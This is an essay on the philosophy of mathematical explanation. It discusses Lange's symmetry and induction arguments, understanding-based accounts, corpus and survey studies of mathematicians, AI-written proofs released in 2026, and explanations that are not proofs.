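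A standard example of symmetry concerns the roots of polynomials. The equation x³ − x² + 3x + 5 = 0 has the solution −1, and its other solutions are 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. In general, if a polynomial has real coefficients and a + bi is a root, then its conjugate a − bi is a root too, so the roots that are not real come in pairs. One can prove this by calculation:

1. The conjugate of a sum is the sum of the conjugates, because (a − bi) + (c − di) = (a + c) − (b + d)i.
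2. The conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates. Multiplying out gives (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i and (a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i.
3. Evaluating a polynomial p takes only addition, multiplication and the coefficients, and a real number is its own conjugate. So p(a − bi) is the conjugate of p(a + bi).
4. If p(a + bi) = 0, then p(a − bi) is the conjugate of 0, which is 0.

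Lange thinks algebraic manipulation of this kind proves the theorem but does not show why it is true. The signs happen to come out right in the second step, and nothing earlier in the proof leads the reader to expect this.

The proof he prefers relies on the exchange of i and −i that also gave the theorem about sums of two squares. The exchange keeps true statements true because i enters the axioms of complex arithmetic only as a number whose square is −1, and the square of −i is −1 too. For example, the equation above contains only real numbers, so the exchange leaves it unchanged and turns the statement that 1 + 2i solves it into the statement that 1 − 2i solves it. The same goes for any root of any polynomial with real coefficients. The theorem's symmetry between a + bi and a − bi therefore comes from the axioms' symmetry between i and −i. The coefficients have to be real because the exchange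 could otherwise change the equation. The only root of x − i = 0 is i, and the exchange turns it into −i, which is a root of a different equation, x + i = 0.

The two proofs are more alike than this suggests. The first two steps of the calculation check that i and −i can be exchanged, and a reader who knows that this is their purpose may find the calculation explanatory. Lange's version adds a reason to expect the check to succeed.

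Bueno and Vivanco (2019) question whether Lange has found a symmetry at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they suggest that the proof depends on a suitable feature of the relevant structure. The word "symmetry" seems fair, since mathematicians use it for any rearrangement of a structure that preserves the relations of interest, and taking conjugates preserves sums, products and every real number. But Lange locates the symmetry in the axioms, and axioms can take different forms. One can define the complex numbers as pairs of real numbers with the rule (a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc). This rule does not mention i, so there is no i to exchange, and one has to calculate to find out that changing (a, b) to (a, −b) preserves sums and products. The symmetry is still there, which suggests that it belongs to the structure. If so, Bueno and Vivanco's description may be the better one,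 and the explanation could lie in the structure whether or not it resembles the result.

The other two features work in a similar way. The striking thing about a theorem may be that it holds in cases that look unrelated, and then its explanation should treat them all alike. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives Desargues's theorem as one of Lange's cases. If the three lines through corresponding corners of two triangles meet at a point, then corresponding sides meet in three points that lie on one line. When the triangles are in different planes this is easy to see. Two corresponding sides always lie in a common plane, so they meet. Their meeting point is in the planes of both triangles, and two planes have only a line in common. Projective geometry, in which parallel lines meet at infinity, makes exceptions for parallel sides unnecessary. Lange holds that the projective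 proof, which derives the flat case from the one in space, explains the flat case, and that the alternatives he considers do not. (He also uses unity to say which truths are coincidences, for example about numbers read off a calculator's keys, and he extends his account to explanations that are not proofs.)

D'Alessandro's examples of simplicity are Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and Thakur's vanishing sum. The explanation of Euler's identity is that e^(iθ) is where 1 ends up after a rotation of θ radians about 0, and a rotation of π radians is half a turn, which takes 1 to −1. Speyer's proof of Thakur's identity also fits Lange's account rather well, because the zero in the result comes from a zero in the setup, the coefficient of z³ in a series.

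D'Alessandro's main objection concerns theorems with no striking feature. Lange says that it makes no sense to ask why such a theorem holds, as opposed to asking for a proof that it does. D'Alessandro replies that some facts look like happenstance until we see a surprisingly deep reason for them. The divisors of 30 are a small example. There are eight of them (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30). Since 30 is 2 × 3 × 5, each divisor comes from choosing whether to include each prime, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 divisors. This seems to explain why there are eight, even though having eight divisors isn't a striking feature of 30.

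Lange could answer that a feature may become striking later, since he accepts that what stands out varies with context. Once we know about the choices, we notice that eight is a power of two. But here the explanation comes first and makes the feature stand out, so the feature can't be what made the explanation an explanation. It is safer to read the theory as describing one common way for proofs to explain. Lange claims only that it fits many cases, though D'Alessandro notes that he sometimes writes as if it fitted all. Colyvan, in *Explanatory and Non-explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians may be using more than one notion of explanation, because no single account seems to cover all the examples.

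### The dispute over induction

The two approaches differ on proofs by induction. Kitcher counts these proofs as explanatory, and they share a pattern that yields theorems all over mathematics. Lange's account gives no general reason to expect the algebra in such a proof to match the striking feature of its theorem. But Lange had argued that proofs by induction don't explain before he gave that account, and he meant the argument to be independent of any theory of explanation.

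Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, uses the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. Let P(n) be the statement that the formula is right for n. The ordinary proof checks P(1) and shows that P(k) implies P(k + 1). One can also start from 5:

1. P(5) is true, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and 5 × 6/2 are both 15.
2. If the formula is right for k, then adding k + 1 gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so it is right for k + 1.
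3. If the formula is right for k and k is greater than 1, then subtracting k gives k(k + 1)/2 − k = (k − 1)k/2, so it is right for k − 1.

If the ordinary proof explains why the formula always holds, then P(1) helps to explain P(5). Lange considers the proof from 5 just as explanatory, and in that proof P(5) helps to explain P(1). Since this would be circular, he concludes that neither proof is explanatory.

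Lange says that an ordinary induction can generally be replaced by one that starts at 5 and goes both up and down, and he concludes that no proof by induction is explanatory. This is too strong, because some inductions work only upward. To prove that 2ⁿ > n, we start with 2 > 1. If 2^k > k, then doubling gives 2^(k + 1) > 2k, and 2k is at least k + 1. To go down, we would halve 2^k > k, but this gives only 2^(k − 1) > k/2, and k/2 is less than the required k − 1 when k > 2. We could prove the lower cases in some other way, but then the two proofs would differ in more than their starting points. Lange's argument does apply to formulas for sums, where the downward step can subtract the term that the upward step adds.

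Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013) object to the step from the general theorem to the case of 5. They say Lange tacitly assumes that a general statement explains its instances, and they reject that assumption. Lange had answered a related worry with an example from physics. Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field at any distance from any long, straight, evenly charged wire, so it also explains the strength 5 centimeters from a particular wire. The comparison is inexact because P(1) is itself a case of the theorem, while Coulomb's law is not one of the facts about wires. If whatever helps to explain a theorem also helped to explain every case of it, P(1) would help to explain itself, so Lange has to make an exception for P(1).

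Still, the objection does not seem to weaken Lange's argument much. An induction reaches the general theorem through its cases, since P(1) leads to P(2), P(2) leads to P(3), and so on. It would be strange if P(1) helped explain why all the cases hold but did not help explain the ones it leads to. Lange can therefore argue that P(1) helps explain P(5) without going through the general theorem.

Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, denies that the two proofs are equally explanatory. The proof from 5 is longer, which he does not think matters in itself, and more disjunctive, meaning that it divides the cases into more groups and argues separately for each. Disjunctive proofs tend to explain badly, and proofs by exhaustion are the extreme case. However, an ordinary induction is a little disjunctive too, because it treats 1 separately from the rest. Saying that ordinary induction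 explains and the proof from 5 does not therefore requires a cutoff between two groups and three, which Baker concedes Lange could call arbitrary.

Baker therefore looks for a difference in kind. Every inductive proof needs a starting case and an upward step, and an ordinary induction is minimal because it has nothing else. An induction that starts at 2 also needs a downward step to reach 1, and one that goes up by twos needs two starting cases. Baker compares these extra parts to the spell in a well-known philosophical example, in which someone casts a spell on a glass of water and the salt in it dissolves. The spell does not help explain this, because salt dissolves in water without one. The comparison does not quite fit the proof from 5, which needs its downward step to prove the first four cases. The step is superfluous only in the sense that a different proof can do without it.

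Baker's reply also relies on the positive whole numbers having a first member. Consider the theorem that n² + n is even for every integer, including the negative ones. Going from k to k + 1 adds 2(k + 1), and going from k to k − 1 subtracts 2k, so each step changes the value by an even number. A proof can start at 0, where the value is 0, or at 5, where it is 30, and either way it needs a step up and a step down. Neither proof is more disjunctive than the other or has a part that the other lacks, so Lange's circle arises again for this theorem.

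In *What inductive explanations could not be*, Dougherty (2017) gives a reply that might also cover the integers. He argues that the proofs from 1 and from 5 are two presentations of a single explanation, and that Lange relies on a problematic notion of when two proofs are the same. Dougherty's own criterion draws on homotopy type theory, a branch of logic that treats proofs as mathematical objects, but a simpler example conveys the rough idea. Let D(n) be the difference between 1 + 2 + … + n and n(n + 1)/2. Going from n to n + 1 adds n + 1 to both, so D never changes. If D is zero for one integer, it is therefore zero for all of them, and we can check either 1 or 5. On this reading, the explanation is mainly that D is constant, and the starting case only tells us its value.

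Lange comes close to this in a footnote, where he suggests that an argument like an induction might explain why a formula holds either for every number or for none, because showing this requires only the inductive steps, not a particular starting case. If so, inductions contain an explanation, though of something slightly weaker than the theorem. To prove the theorem itself, one still has to find the value of D somewhere, and Lange can ask why a fact about 5 should be even part of the reason for a fact about 1.

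Baker has some doubts about the ban on explanatory circles when each fact only partly explains the other, but he does not develop them. Lange bans circles because if F explains G and G explains H, then F plausibly explains H, so a fact in a circle would explain itself. He allows that someone could break the symmetry by believing that 1 is prior to the other numbers, and so accept ordinary inductions as explanatory while rejecting those that start from 5. Lange finds this priority dubious but does not argue against it.

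We often define the positive whole numbers by starting with 1 and repeatedly adding 1, and we can define the running totals in the same order, each from the one before. Anyone who takes the direction of explanation from definitions, as Gijsbers does, then has a positive reason to think that P(1) helps to explain P(5) and not the reverse. McCarthy, in *Induction, constructivity, and grounding*, also gives inductive proofs an explanatory role, using two principles that resemble a constructive theory of meaning. On such a theory, a proof of a statement about all numbers is a method for producing a proof of the statement for any given number. Ordinary induction provides such a method. For example, it proves P(5) by taking four steps up from P(1).

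Cariani (2011), whom the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia article also discusses, prefers the ordinary proof because it is simpler, but suspects that there is no single answer for all inductive proofs. The examples of 2ⁿ > n and n² + n support this suspicion, since Lange's argument does not apply to the first, nor Baker's reply to the second.

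## Does a proof explain by producing understanding in its reader?

Resnik and Kushner recount how the logician Solomon Feferman gave Steiner a proof that seemed intuitively explanatory and challenged him to find its characterizing property, which Steiner did. In *Functional explanation in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2019) note that Feferman had found the proof explanatory without seeing any such property, so he must have been going by something else. They think people who find a proof explanatory are noticing that they understand more than they did before reading it.

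They also think the proof is explanatory because it produces this gain in the reader's understanding. This is an understanding account of explanation. Their definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. A person explains a fact to an audience by producing something, such as a text or a diagram, that improves the audience's understanding of the fact once they have properly taken it in. The person must also intend this result. The word "properly" excludes shortcuts such as a magician putting the understanding straight into someone's head.

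The kind of understanding they mean comes in degrees. One person can understand marine biology better than another, but understanding that a train goes through Derby doesn't come in degrees. Learning that a theorem is true is like learning about the train, so a proof that verifies the theorem need not add this kind of understanding. Following Christoph Kelp, they say that fully understanding a subject would mean having complete and perfectly connected knowledge of it, and that people understand it better the closer their knowledge comes to this.

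### Schemas and working memory

In psychology, a schema is a structure in long-term memory that lets a person treat many pieces of information as one. For example, the telephone number 01123 581321 is hard to keep in mind until someone notices that its digits are the start of the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. For Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, understanding something means having a sufficiently well-organized schema of it.

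New schemas have to pass through working memory, where conscious thinking happens. Working memory holds about seven items at most and loses them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Someone reading a proof therefore has to pick out the important parts, recall whatever they already know that bears on them, and combine the two before losing track. From this, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos predict that a typical explanatory proof will have three properties:

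1. It directs the reader's attention to the important ideas.
2. It makes the new information easy to connect with schemas the reader already has.
3. It divides the information between pictures and words, which working memory handles separately, so that the reader is less likely to run out of room.

They use the same psychology to explain why earlier theories of explanation work as well as they do. A characterizing property that appears in both the theorem and the proof reminds the reader of the relevant schema. Lange's striking features direct the reader's attention, and Kitcher's unification merges separate schemas. On this view, Steiner, Kitcher and Lange each found something that often helps readers understand and mistook it for the definition of explanation.

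This is an attractive way to make sense of theories that all have good examples and good counterexamples, but the psychology is loose enough to fit many other features. Clear headings also direct a reader's attention, so on this account a better layout can make a proof more explanatory without changing the mathematics.

One of their examples asks how often the digit 7 appears in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. We can count the sevens in stages, finding 20 up to 100, 300 up to 1,000, 4,000 up to 10,000 and 50,000 up to 99,999. Alternatively, we can include 0 and write every number with five digits, so that 306 becomes 00306. The list then contains each combination of five digits exactly once, so all ten digits appear equally often. The list has 500,000 digits in total, and a tenth of them, or 50,000, are sevens.

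Lange considers only the argument from combinations explanatory. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos agree. They say that the count in stages relies on things most readers already understand very well, while in the argument from combinations readers learn to treat numerals as strings of symbols and connect them with methods for counting combinations. But a dependence account can also explain the difference, because the argument from combinations shows that the answer does not depend on anything special about 7, and the count in stages does not make this clear. So we can't tell from this example which kind of account is right.

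Proofs by contradiction may be more useful for this. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, suppose there is a largest one, p. Multiply all the primes up to p and add 1. Dividing the result by any of these primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor larger than p, which contradicts the supposition. Colyvan judges this proof unexplanatory. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest this is because readers have no schema for a largest prime and can't form a coherent one.

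However, we can leave out the supposition. For any prime p, the same multiplication gives a number with a prime factor larger than p, so there is always a larger prime. If Inglis and Mejía-Ramos are right about the trouble with proof by contradiction, this small change should make the proof noticeably more explanatory. On a dependence account, it should make little difference, since the theorem depends on the same facts about division either way.

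They propose a different experiment, in which mathematicians read one proof normally and another while making up random numbers, a task that uses working memory. They predict that the mathematicians will rate the proof they read while distracted as less explanatory. That result would show that the ratings depend on the reader's state. A defender of a dependence account could reply that distracted readers miss some of what a proof shows.

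### Explanatory for whom?

One objection is that this makes explanation subjective. A proof that relies on some property of prime numbers may enlighten a student who knows the property, baffle one who doesn't, and teach an expert nothing. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos accept this variation but think it has limits. People know different things, but their minds are built in much the same way, with a small working memory and separate channels for pictures and words. We should therefore expect a fair amount of agreement about which proofs explain. D'Alessandro and Lehet, who defend another understanding account in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, reply similarly. The reply shows that psychologists can generalize about explanatory proofs, but their generalizations would apply only to human readers.

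If a proof explains by adding to the reader's understanding, it seems to stop explaining once the reader has grasped it. For example, we can prove that 2 is the only even prime by pointing out that any larger even number is divisible by 2. Colyvan calls this proof explanatory, but as an expert he presumably learned nothing from it. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos say that he had less experienced readers in mind, as teachers do when they choose a proof for a class.

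D'Alessandro and Lehet think a proof can still explain its theorem to someone who has thoroughly mastered it. They suggest counting a proof as explanatory if it makes appropriate use of the reader's schemas, whether or not it improves them. They also point out that an account based on understanding can treat an explanation as information that could produce understanding, or typically would, rather than information that actually does. A proof would then remain explanatory even when its readers have nothing left to learn from it.

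Their main objection is to the schemas themselves. If someone types a six-digit number by running along a row of calculator keys and back, such as 123321, the number is always divisible by 37. A few lines of algebra show why, using little more than the fact that the three digits are evenly spaced. D'Alessandro and Lehet consider this a perfectly good explanation, although a reader comes away knowing almost nothing else about such numbers. Graph theorists, by contrast, know a great deal about coloring maps, but many say they still don't understand why four colors are always enough. So a well-organized schema seems neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why a particular theorem holds.

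Inglis and Mejía-Ramos could answer that explaining is a matter of degree and that the context sets the threshold. But the algebra explains a trivial fact fully, not just better than a worse explanation does.

D'Alessandro and Lehet propose that a proof explains when it gives its reader understanding by meeting an explanatory objective. The reader may want to know what a theorem depends on, to connect it with other parts of mathematics, to see intuitively why it holds, or to find out why a surprising fact should have been expected. These objectives resemble one another in various ways but share no single feature. Whether a proof meets an objective is a matter of fact, so a reader can be wrong about it.

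This account seems more plausible than one based on schemas alone, but it gives up part of what made the understanding account distinctive. If a reader wants to know what a theorem depends on, the mathematics determines whether a proof shows it. The reader only supplies the objective and recognizes that the proof meets it.

### Do mathematicians talk about explanation?

The argument over whether mathematics contains explanations has partly been about how mathematicians talk. Steiner claimed that they routinely distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that only demonstrate. Resnik and Kushner answered that mathematicians "rarely describe themselves as explaining". Mark Zelcer, who argued in 2013 that there is no such thing as mathematical explanation, acknowledged that philosophers had found some exceptions but thought them rather exotic. He complained that nobody had analyzed standard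 texts systematically.

Mejía-Ramos, Alcock and colleagues, in *Using corpus linguistics to investigate mathematical explanation*, did this for research papers that mathematicians and physicists had posted online in 2009. The papers from January to April included 5,087 in mathematics, with about 31 million words, and 11,787 in physics, with about 59 million. The researchers counted "explain" and 17 related words, such as "explanation" and "unexplained". These words occurred 159 times per million words in mathematics and 363 times in physics, compared with roughly 250 to 260 in general English. At least one appeared in 37% of the mathematics papers and 55% of the physics papers. The rates were almost the same in papers from May to August, at 164 per million in mathematics and 352 in physics.

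So mathematicians write about explaining less than half as often as physicists do, and they use words like "prove" and "proof" about 23 times as often as words like "explain". Still, words like "explain" appear in more than a third of papers, so they are not rare. The count is only a rough guide to explanation, because it includes promises to explain notation as well as claims to explain why a theorem holds, and it leaves out good explanations that use none of these words.

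Mejía-Ramos and colleagues also found that the mathematicians wrote "explain how" nearly twice as often as "explain why" (458 times against 247, including variants such as "explains how"), while the physicists preferred "why". They suggest that philosophers may be wrong to concentrate on explaining why. But they separately counted 312 uses of phrases like "the reason why" in the same mathematics papers, and adding these brings the total for "why" to 559, above the total for "how". Counting more phrases about "how" could reverse the order again, so these counts don't show which kind of question interests mathematicians more.

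*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, by Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, describes how Weber and Frans reply to the skeptics by separating two aims a philosopher might have. What mathematicians actually do is crucial for a philosopher who wants to describe their explanations. It matters less for one who wants to work out what kinds of explanation mathematicians ought to value, although even an ideal must eventually be compared with practice. Low word counts would therefore not be enough to show that explanation is unimportant in mathematics.

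Resnik and Kushner also argued that what counts as an explanation depends on which question someone is asking. On D'Alessandro and Lehet's account, people with different objectives do need different proofs, but this doesn't make explanation any less objective. This answer works only if people can tell explanatory proofs from others reasonably well. Resnik and Kushner doubted that too, calling our intuitions about such proofs "weak, sparse and ill-defined".

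### Ranking nine proofs

Mejía Ramos and colleagues tested these intuitions with nine arguments from Philip Ording's *99 Variations on a Proof*. All nine concern the same result: if x is a real number and x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. On a website, 38 mathematicians, 16 from the University of Auckland and 22 from Rutgers University, saw two of the arguments at a time and chose the one that better explained why the result holds. Each made 20 choices, for a total of 760. The researchers asked them not to focus on how a particular audience might receive the argument, hoping that this would lead them to judge the proofs by the standard of a dependence account.

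People are usually better at comparing two things than at rating one on a scale. It is easier to say which of two rooms is warmer than to give the temperature of either. A standard statistical model turns such comparisons into scores. If two proofs have scores a and b, the model gives the first a probability of

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

of winning a comparison between them. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The nine arguments scored as follows.

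| Argument | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges and factors the equation in a short piece of prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factored equation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Checks 1 and 4, then shows that a third solution would make 1 equal to 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the equation fails if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
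| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Uses the Taylor expansion of the polynomial | −0.25 |
| Visual | Deforms a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Uses a computer to find solutions at or very near 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, the researchers split the mathematicians at random into two groups, scored the proofs separately for each group, and correlated the two sets of scores. Over 1,000 such splits, the average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores from Auckland and Rutgers also correlated at 0.909, so the agreement does not come from the habits of a single department.

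This is good evidence against the claim that mathematicians' intuitions are too weak to study, but the figure of 0.947 makes the agreement look stronger than it is. It compares group averages, which can be close even when individual members often disagree. It is also high in large part because of the visual and experimental arguments, which account for about two-thirds of the variation in the scores and may not be proofs at all. Mathematicians could agree that a computer's approximation is a poor explanation and still disagree about ordinary proofs.

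The mathematicians largely agreed on a ranking, but the experiment doesn't show that they were judging a common property. The elementary and two-column proofs use the same argument and differ mainly in how much detail they give, yet the model implies that mathematicians would prefer the elementary one about 85% of the time. If they were judging only what the result depends on, the two should have scored about the same. The researchers suspect that the two-column proof's extra detail hinders readers who don't need it, which would fit the view that a proof explains by producing understanding. But the mathematicians may simply have preferred the better-written proof. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the researchers did not collect the mathematicians' reasons or have a comparison group choose the clearer or more elegant proof.

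Some of the other results count against philosophers' views. Lange thinks there is nothing to explain in a result with no striking feature, but the mathematicians compared explanations of an unremarkable equation and mostly agreed. They had to choose one proof each time, so their agreement is better evidence against Lange than the fact that they answered. The contradiction proof did well and the visual one badly, contrary to what philosophers often say about such proofs. With only one example of each kind, this finding is little more than a reason for further experiments.

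An earlier study by Inglis and Andrew Aberdein had suggested much less agreement. They asked 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof using 20 adjectives and did not find a high level of agreement. But "explanatory" was not one of the adjectives, so the new results are compatible with theirs. Mejía Ramos and colleagues note that if proofs explain by producing understanding, we should expect less agreement about harder or more specialized proofs, because readers' knowledge of the subject would vary more.

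### Proofs written by AI systems

Proofs written by AI systems raise the question of whether a proof can explain before anyone has understood it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that many of the results still lack independent verification. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that there were several retractions and amendments within days of the release.

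Many of the proofs come with a version for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, the theorem is almost certainly true. But Lean would accept both a proof by exhaustion and the dot proof about odd numbers, so we can't tell from the check whether a proof explains its theorem.

Mathematicians' first public comments don't settle this either. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human would receive an instant Fields Medal for the result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the primes. He was praising the achievement and didn't address what a reader would learn from the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, which quotes him, also describes an earlier open letter in which more than two dozen Fields medalists warned that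 the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that after the release, Tao shared a statement from a group that wants mathematics to center on human understanding. The group also asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

These are reasons to worry that mathematicians will end up with theorems they don't understand, not judgments that particular proofs fail to explain. Information Age quotes an unnamed senior mathematician who comes closest to such a judgment. He tried to read the manuscript on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The fault may be in the writing rather than the argument.

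A proof may contain a reason why its result is true that nobody has understood yet, which is different from containing no such reason. Suppose that Lean accepts two proofs that the digit 7 appears 50,000 times in the numbers up to 99,999. The first counts the 7s number by number. The second uses the argument from combinations, but spreads it over thousands of lines full of meaningless names. At first a reader may get nothing from either proof. With enough work, the reader could find in the second proof the idea that every digit appears equally often, but the first doesn't contain that idea.

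On a dependence account, the badly written proof may explain the theorem before anyone has understood it. On an understanding account that requires actual understanding, it doesn't explain the theorem until someone understands it. If a proof only has to be capable of producing understanding, it explains from the start. This second version of the understanding account seems more sensible, since the proof doesn't change when someone finally understands it. But its defenders have to specify whose understanding counts. If they mean human readers with plenty of time and help, a proof too long for any of them to take in explains nothing, however orderly it is. The same problem arises for explanations of neural networks that no human can read.

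The practical way to find out which kind of proof the model has written is to work through the manuscripts. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, and says it will fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results. An earlier case is somewhat encouraging. In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says this work has already inspired further developments, though the company has an interest in saying so. If other people adapted the argument, they must have understood at least part of it, but mathematicians can also use a theorem without understanding its proof.

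If readers find a reason in one of the new manuscripts, then the proof contained one. If they don't, the proof may contain no reason, or the readers may lack the background to recognize it. Even if the proof contains no reason, the theorem may still have one. The theorem about the digit 7, for example, has both a tally and an explanation.

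## Can something explain a mathematical fact without proving it?

The accounts so far are mostly about which proofs explain. D'Alessandro calls the assumption behind this focus proof chauvinism, the view that all or most mathematical explanations involve explanatory proofs in an essential way. Michael Scriven argued that explanations outside mathematics don't always need laws. If you knock over an ink bottle while reaching for a cigarette, you can explain the stain on the carpet without quoting any. He was objecting to an older theory from the philosophy of science, on which every explanation is a deduction from general laws, and which one could otherwise use to defend proof chauvinism. But his example isn't mathematical, so proof chauvinism still has to be tested on mathematical cases.

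### A proof that breaks down

The derivative of a sum of finitely many functions is the sum of their derivatives. With infinitely many functions, this rule can fail. Lange's *Mathematical Explanations that are Not Proofs* discusses an argument that mathematicians regard as explaining why, although it isn't a proof. The argument goes through a proof of the finite rule and identifies the step that doesn't work for infinitely many functions.

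The derivative of f at a is the number that (f(a + h) − f(a))/h approaches as h shrinks to 0. More exactly, for any margin of error there is a positive number δ such that this quotient is within the margin of the derivative whenever h is nonzero and closer to 0 than δ. Suppose n functions have derivatives at a, and choose a margin ε for their sum.

1. The quotient for the sum is the sum of the n separate quotients.
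2. Give each function a margin of ε/n. Each function then has its own positive δ, which keeps its quotient within that margin.
3. Take the smallest of these n numbers. It is positive, and when h is closer to 0 than this, all n quotients are within their margins at once.
4. The total error is then less than n × ε/n = ε, so the quotient for the sum approaches the sum of the derivatives.

With infinitely many functions, we can still divide up the margin, for example into ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, and each function has its own positive δ. But infinitely many positive numbers may have no smallest member. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … eventually fall below any positive number. If the δs do the same, no h is small enough for all the functions at once, and the third step fails.

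The rule fails, for example, when the first N functions add up to sin(Nx)/√N. (The first function is sin x, and each later one is the current total minus the previous total.) A sine is never larger than 1, so these totals shrink to 0 at every x. The infinite sum is therefore 0 everywhere, and so is its derivative. But the first N derivatives at 0 add up to √N, which grows without limit. When N is 10,000, the total never rises above 0.01, yet its slope at 0 is 100, and it returns to 0 at about x = 0.0003. The curve stays close to its slope at 0 only over a stretch that gets shorter as N grows, which is why no single δ works for every function. If we divide by N instead of √N, the derivatives at 0 add up to 1, which is still not 0.

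The sine waves prove that the two can differ, but they give little idea of why the number of functions matters. In D'Alessandro's summary of Lange's view, the striking feature of the result is the difference between the finite and infinite cases. The failed step explains this difference by showing how a second one affects the rule. The second difference is that a finite set of positive numbers always has a smallest member, while an infinite set may not.

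The failed step does not prove that the rule fails, only that we can't prove the infinite rule in this way. In fact, the step can fail while the rule holds. Let the first N functions add up to (1 − cos(Nx))/N. These totals also shrink to 0 everywhere, and their derivatives at 0 are all 0, so the rule gives the right answer. But when h = π/N, the quotient for the first N functions is 2/π, or about 0.64, however large N is. So no single δ can keep the total error below 0.6. (Frans and Weber's argument about the Butterfly Theorem overlooked the same possibility.)

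Not every broken proof explains something, either. We can also prove the finite rule by induction, adding one function at a time. This proof fails for infinite sums because adding one at a time never reaches infinitely many functions. But induction fails in the same way for rules that have no exceptions. For example, doubling every term of an infinite sum with a finite total always doubles the total, but induction on the number of terms can't prove this.

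The missing δ is more informative because the four steps work, and the rule holds, whenever the infinitely many δs have a smallest. One example is 1 + x + x² + x³ + … at x = 0. If ε is less than 1, the margins ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on allow a smallest δ of ε/8, and both sides of the rule equal 1. So the failed proof gives a sufficient condition for the rule, which every finite sum meets. That seems a good reason to call the failed proof an explanation.

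### A theorem cited as the reason

*The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* had already noted in 2005 that some explanations in mathematics are not proofs. D'Alessandro collects passages in which mathematicians cite theorems instead. In one of them, Eli Maor states without proof that a whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when every prime of the form 4k + 3 appears an even number of times in its factorization. Maor adds that this theorem explains why 12 is not a sum of two squares. (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, and 3 appears only once.)

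Some formal theories exclude this kind of explanation. A standard definition implies that a person already knows every mathematical fact, so no such fact can be part of an explanation. Halpern's *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (2025) solves this problem by allowing impossible worlds, as Baron and colleagues did for counterfactuals.

Authors like Maor may have a proof of the theorem in mind. D'Alessandro replies that, if so, they would have pointed out which part of the proof is explanatory, and they don't.

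Lange agrees that a theorem can explain its instances. For example, the theorem about conjugate roots explains why 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i both solve x³ − x² + 3x + 5 = 0. But he thinks a theorem can do this only if it has a proof that treats all its instances alike.

D'Alessandro's first objection is that some theorems explain facts that aren't instances of them. The factorization x⁴ − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)(x² + 1) explains why the roots of x⁴ − 1 have different algebraic properties. For example, 1 solves x − 1 = 0, while i solves x² + 1 = 0. Lange's condition does not apply to such cases, so it is at best part of a theory of mathematical explanation.

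His other objection is that mathematicians judge what an unproved statement would explain if it were true. One of his examples concerns the four-color theorem. If we represent the regions of a map as points and connect two points when their regions share a border, we get a planar graph, meaning one that we can draw without crossing lines. A graph is planar exactly when it does not contain, in a certain technical sense, either of two smaller graphs. In one of these, K₅, all five points connect to one another, so it needs five colors. The other has two groups of three points, with each point connected to all three in the other group, and it needs only two colors. It is easy to see why a graph that contains K₅ might need more than four colors, but it is less clear why the other graph should matter.

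In 1943 Hugo Hadwiger conjectured that for every number t, not just four, t colors are enough for any graph that does not contain t + 1 points all connected to one another, even after connected points are merged. The case of t = 4 is equivalent to the four-color theorem. Paul Seymour, a graph theorist, presents the conjecture while looking for the "real" reason for that theorem, and D'Alessandro takes him to mean that the conjecture would supply it if true. When D'Alessandro wrote, nobody had much idea what a proof of the conjecture would look like. Even if there turned out to be no proof of the kind Lange requires, he sees no reason to think anyone would change their mind about whether the conjecture explains the theorem.

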